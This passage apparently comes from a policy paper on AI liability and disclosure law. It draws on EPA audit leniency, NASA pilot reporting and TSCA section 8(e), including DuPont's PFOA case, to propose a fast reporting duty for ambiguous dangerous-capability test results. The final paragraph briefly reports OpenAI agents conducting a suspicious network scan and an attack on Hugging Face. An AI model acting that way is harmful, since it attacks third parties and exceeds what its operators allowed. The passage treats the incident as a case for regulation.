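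Courts should admit the test results, because victims usually have no other way to show what the developer knew, and a company could otherwise put every embarrassing result into a protected file. The environmental evidence also suggests that secrecy does little to encourage audits. But the law should limit how far the results can increase the payment. In the example with imperfect safeguards, testing stops being worthwhile once the total payment exceeds three and a half times the harm. A legislature could keep full compensation for victims but rule out punitive damages for a developer that tested properly, reported the result promptly and installed the safeguards that experts recommended.

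American drug regulations contain another modest protection. Companies must report serious side effects to the Food and Drug Administration, but the regulations state that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused them. An AI law could say the same about a report that a model may have crossed a danger threshold. Developers could then worry less about how they word a report of a doubtful result.

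Reduced penalties for early disclosure need conditions, or companies will disclose violations only when they are about to be caught. For example, under its audit policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can waive the punitive part of a civil penalty if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, disclosed it within 21 days and generally corrected it within 60. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation by chance gets a 75% reduction. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law, and the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm.

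Aviation has a similar bargain. American pilots who report an inadvertent violation to NASA's reporting system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or licence suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports, but pilots can usually tell when they have made a mistake, which is harder for AI companies.

For AI, the deadline for disclosure matters most. A developer should get little credit for disclosing a dangerous result after an attack, or after an employee has told a journalist, but a good deal of credit for disclosing one while the regulator can still ask for safeguards. The reduction should apply to fines and not to compensation, since the victims did not agree to it.

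### Reporting before anyone knows

A duty to report can also begin well before a company knows its product is dangerous. Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), passed in 1976, applies when a chemical company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk. The company must immediately inform the EPA unless it knows the agency already has the information. In its guidance, the EPA generally allows 30 days and warns companies not to wait for conclusive evidence. It also treats a company as having the information once it reaches any employee who can appreciate its significance. This rule largely avoids the dispute over whether a court may combine what different employees know.

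DuPont's handling of PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, shows both the value of such a duty and how easily a company can ignore it. In 1981, DuPont learned that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. It later found the chemical in drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. The EPA received the 1981 blood results only in 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained company documents through a lawsuit. The agency began a case in 2004, and DuPont argued that it had no duty to report because the information did not show a substantial risk. In 2005 it agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability.

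To win on section 8(e), the EPA would have needed to prove only that DuPont had information pointing reasonably to a substantial risk and did not send it to the agency. That is much easier to prove from documents than that someone at the company believed PFOA was harming babies. But the payment was less than 0.1% of DuPont's annual sales and came more than twenty years late. Companies have little reason to report when the penalty is that small and uncertain.

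The EPA got better results when it combined the duty with leniency. In 1991 it invited chemical companies to search their files for studies they should have reported. Participants paid a fixed amount for each late study, up to $1 million per company. More than 100 companies joined and handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports. This suggests that a great deal of information had stayed in company files despite the duty, and that companies will disclose it when they can predict the cost. Some of the studies may have shown little danger, since a company that had reached the maximum could send in doubtful ones without paying more.

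A law modelled on section 8(e) would suit ambiguous AI results well. It could require a developer to report whenever an adequate test failed to rule out a serious danger. For the 40-task test with a danger line of 50%, the developer would report any score of 14 or more. The report would contain the score, the method and the developer's interpretation, but the developer would not have to claim that the model was dangerous. Many reports would be false alarms, and regulators would need enough staff to read them.

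Such a duty alone would not solve the original problem and could make ignorance more attractive, because Section 8(e) covers information a company has obtained and does not require it to run new tests. The law would also need to require developers to test, or to install safeguards when they had not tested.

The reporting deadline would have to be shorter than the 30 days allowed for chemicals. OpenAI's on-call staff traced a suspicious network scan to its agents on 27 June 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 7 July. A 30-day deadline would have expired two weeks after the attack ended. Under a 72-hour deadline, like the one New York will apply to safety incidents from January, a regulator would have had the report by 30 June, a week before the attack began.
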